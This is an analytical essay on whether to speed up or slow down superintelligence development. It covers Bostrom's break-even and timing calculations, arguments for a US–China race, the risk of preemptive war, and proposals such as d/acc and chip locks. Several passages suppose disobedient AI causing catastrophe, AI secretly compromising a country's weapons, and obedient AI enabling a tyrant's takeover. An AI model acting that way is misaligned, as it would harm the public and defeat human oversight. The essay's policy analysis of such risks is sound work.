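The break-even calculation includes no harm except extinction, but about 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people already alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

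Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33%.

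A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best waiting time is

t = (1/s) × ln[p × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk if the launch happened today, s is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these results:

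| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the starting risk is high and progress on safety is neither very slow nor very fast. With very slow progress, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and with very fast progress, the work is finished before a long wait is needed.

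The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. In it, everybody has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the world's death rate is about 0.75%, because most people are far from old age. It is fairer to equate one year's deaths with a 0.75% chance of killing everybody. If AI would have saved all those people, getting it a year sooner could be worth up to about 0.75 percentage points of added risk, 15 times the limit in the main example. But new treatments need trials and factories, as Bostrom acknowledges, so AI would not save everyone in its first year.

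Most of the difference between 0.05 and 0.75 comes from ethical views. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future will accept very little risk for speed, while someone who counts only people alive today will accept much more. Bostrom doesn't claim the second view is the whole truth. According to a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he originally planned to include a matching analysis of how to minimise existential risk but set it aside for later.

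A reader on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the same paper as a general case for acceleration anyway. The mathematician Olle Häggström largely reads it that way. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI might kill him before he turns 65. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests the model is meant to serve.

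Bostrom's practical advice is less extreme than readers might expect from the 97% figure. He recommends moving quickly towards highly capable AI and then being ready to pause before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. In many of the models, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

These calculations also imply that individuals should disagree about when to launch. Old and sick people gain most from an early launch because they are the least likely to survive a delay, and Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China are all over 70. A ruler who hoped that AI would prevent his own death would have a personal reason to rush, which most of his citizens don't share.

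### Getting there before the autocracies

The case for a race doesn't depend on background risk. Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that once AI can do AI research, progress could be so fast that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this and several similar predictions. Aschenbrenner expects the leader's military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear weapons. He therefore argues that the United States and its allies should get far enough ahead to be sure of winning, then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in its affairs.

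Dario Amodei has made a related argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he hoped that democracies could use AI to gain a lasting military advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Adolescence of Technology* is more worried in tone. In it, he writes that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether political systems are mature enough to handle the power it will bring. He wants governments to regulate AI, but with rules as limited and simple as possible until there is stronger evidence of danger.

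Amodei has also long supported restricting sales of advanced chips to China. This is a way to lengthen a lead by slowing the rival, so a person can want democracies to stay ahead without wanting them to go faster. A longer lead could also leave more time for safety work. Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive kinds of pause is for a leading developer to use up its lead on such work, because this needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he judges that today's leads are only a few months long.

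The case for racing rests on four assumptions:

- The winner gains a decisive military advantage.
- It keeps control of its AI.
- It remains a democracy.
- Its rival would otherwise get there first.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if an autocracy wins the race to build advanced AI and 5% if a democracy wins, and that racing raises the democracy's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Racing then removes one percentage point of extinction risk (20% of the five-point difference), so it is safer only if the haste adds less than that. These numbers are invented, but they justify far more haste than background risk did. Supporters of a race may also care more about preventing a permanent dictatorship than about preventing extinction, and their case is stronger on that ground.

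### What a race might set off

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument but argues against racing. If superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could hack data centres and chip factories, or strike them with conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. A country could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, couldn't detect the project, or thought they might win the race themselves, in which case its own victory would be far from certain.

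Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles. Each side could believe that it was ahead, or that it was about to fall hopelessly behind. AI could also secretly compromise a country's weapons before a war, and its leaders might then enter a confrontation they would have avoided had they known. A race could therefore increase the risk from rulers that acceleration is meant to reduce.

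Aschenbrenner recognises that a losing side might try last-minute military sabotage, and the offer to China is meant to prevent it. But nobody could force the country making the offer to keep its word once it became all-powerful, so China's leaders might reasonably prefer to act while they still could.

Supporters of racing answer that restraint is useless if the other side cheats. Katzke and Futerman reply that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too, but would rather race than be left behind. In an invented example, a country values shared restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a mutual race at 2, and holding back alone at 1. Restraint is then its best choice whenever it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back.

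Inspections could raise that confidence. Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI. That may be too hopeful, since the same data centres can serve both. But Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, so an American rush to build it first might prompt China to start racing.

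A race could also change how the winning country is governed. An AI that could defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, and Katzke and Futerman expect a race to create that power quickly and secretly, with little public debate. A national crash programme would make an autocracy less likely to overtake the democracies, but it could help a democratic leader seize power with an AI company's support.

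Some of the people who want AI built faster also profit from it. Amodei runs an AI company, and Aschenbrenner's firm invests in the industry. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to examine their assumptions closely.

### AI that obeys a tyrant

The growth argument and the racing argument both depend on AI that its owners can control, and a would-be dictator needs the same thing. Making AI more obedient can therefore reduce the danger from AI itself while increasing the danger from its owners.

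*Misalignment or misuse?* treats this dilemma as a trade-off to measure rather than a logical trap. Suppose disobedient AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and obedient AI a 10% chance, through misuse by rulers. If better research raises the chance of getting obedient AI from 50% to 90%, the total risk falls from 30% to 14%, but the part that comes from misuse nearly doubles, from 5% to 9%. On these made-up figures, the research is still well worth doing.

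The paper argues that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements on them, plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. It suggests approaches that could avoid this, including making AI systems harder to manipulate, placing outside controls on what they can do, and above all better governance. All of these take time. Developers have a commercial reason to make AI that follows its customers' instructions, but much less reason to make AI that refuses its most powerful customer. If they are rushed, they are likely to work more on the first than on the second.

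An accelerationist can answer that the solution is to give everyone AI. If rival companies, courts, journalists and foreign governments all have strong systems, no single ruler can dominate them. Fast, open development might spread AI more widely than slow development under government supervision. This is a serious reply to the worry about dictatorship, but it brings back the problem of many small groups having access to dangerous weapons. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument for a race, where the aim is a decisive lead for one side.

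### Fear as a route to central control

The investor Peter Thiel has argued in lectures and interviews that a world tyrant, whom he calls the Antichrist, would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety. Thiel doesn't deny that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI are dangerous, but he thinks people worry too little about the government they might accept as protection. One of his examples is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, with its policing and global governance.

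The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes and says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. In an earlier essay, he warned that safety rules could leave a few large companies in control of the technology, under government protection.

Bostrom is not an accelerationist of their kind, but he supports this worry in more detail. His 2026 paper lists more than a dozen ways a pause on AI could backfire, several of which would concentrate power. A government enforcing a pause might build strong means of control, which could make the future more totalitarian. If the rules exempted national security, AI work would move from companies into the armed forces, where the public sees less and a coup might be easier. A strict worldwide ban might also never end, because no one anywhere could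 show what the technology could do.

These are good reasons to be careful about how governments restrict AI, but weaker reasons to build it faster. Racing also concentrates power. The programme like the Manhattan Project that was recommended to Congress in 2024 would put the most advanced AI under one government, in secret. The US government also took control of leading models without a pause, through its export-control order to Anthropic in June 2026. Thiel himself co-founded Palantir, the company behind Maven.

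Restrictions also differ greatly in how much control they need. Having inspectors check that the largest data centres are idle for six months would affect a few companies and require far less control than putting a camera around every citizen's neck. Thiel and Andreessen could reply that governments seldom give up powers they take in an emergency.

They could also argue that delay may make control harsher. Bostrom notes that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, until ordinary computers could run dangerous AI. A government trying to prevent this would then have to watch millions of people instead of a few companies. This is probably their best argument, although it counts against long bans much more than against short pauses.

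Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model does not support Andreessen's position. They write that if he means society should never give up much consumption for safety, "it is not for reasons presented in this paper". In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner.

### Speeding up only what protects

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that central control is dangerous, but argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up. He favours those that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

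This weakens the exposure argument. In the main break-even example, AI would remove half of the background risk. If vaccines and other narrow tools could remove half of that share without advanced AI, only a quarter of the background risk would be left for AI to remove. The most risk that haste could add and still break even would then fall from 0.05 to 0.025 percentage points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all technology. In one of their examples, protection improves on a fixed schedule and the danger from other technology grows slowly enough that humanity might survive. Speeding up only the dangerous technology in that example makes catastrophe certain. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes a similar view and proposes directing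 effort towards goals other than faster science, without slowing science down.

Accelerationists have two answers. First, advanced AI may be the quickest way to invent the protective tools, so holding back AI would delay them too. Second, nobody can reliably sort technologies into safe and dangerous ones. Much of the knowledge behind a vaccine also helps someone who wants to make a disease worse, and a country with a missile shield could be more willing to attack because it would no longer fear retaliation. Whoever does the sorting also gains a good deal of power.

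Protective technology would also help less against a ruler than against a terrorist. Better vaccines, shelters and emergency food would limit the reach of a ruler's attack and so make extinction less likely, but they would not stop a president from launching missiles at cities.

Buterin has made one proposal that does bear on concentrated power. In early 2025 he suggested that industrial AI chips could contain a lock that needs fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. If the bodies withheld their signatures, the world's available computing power would drop sharply for a year or two. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. The lock is designed to make it hard to reduce the number of people who must cooperate, but a government able to make its own chips could leave it out.
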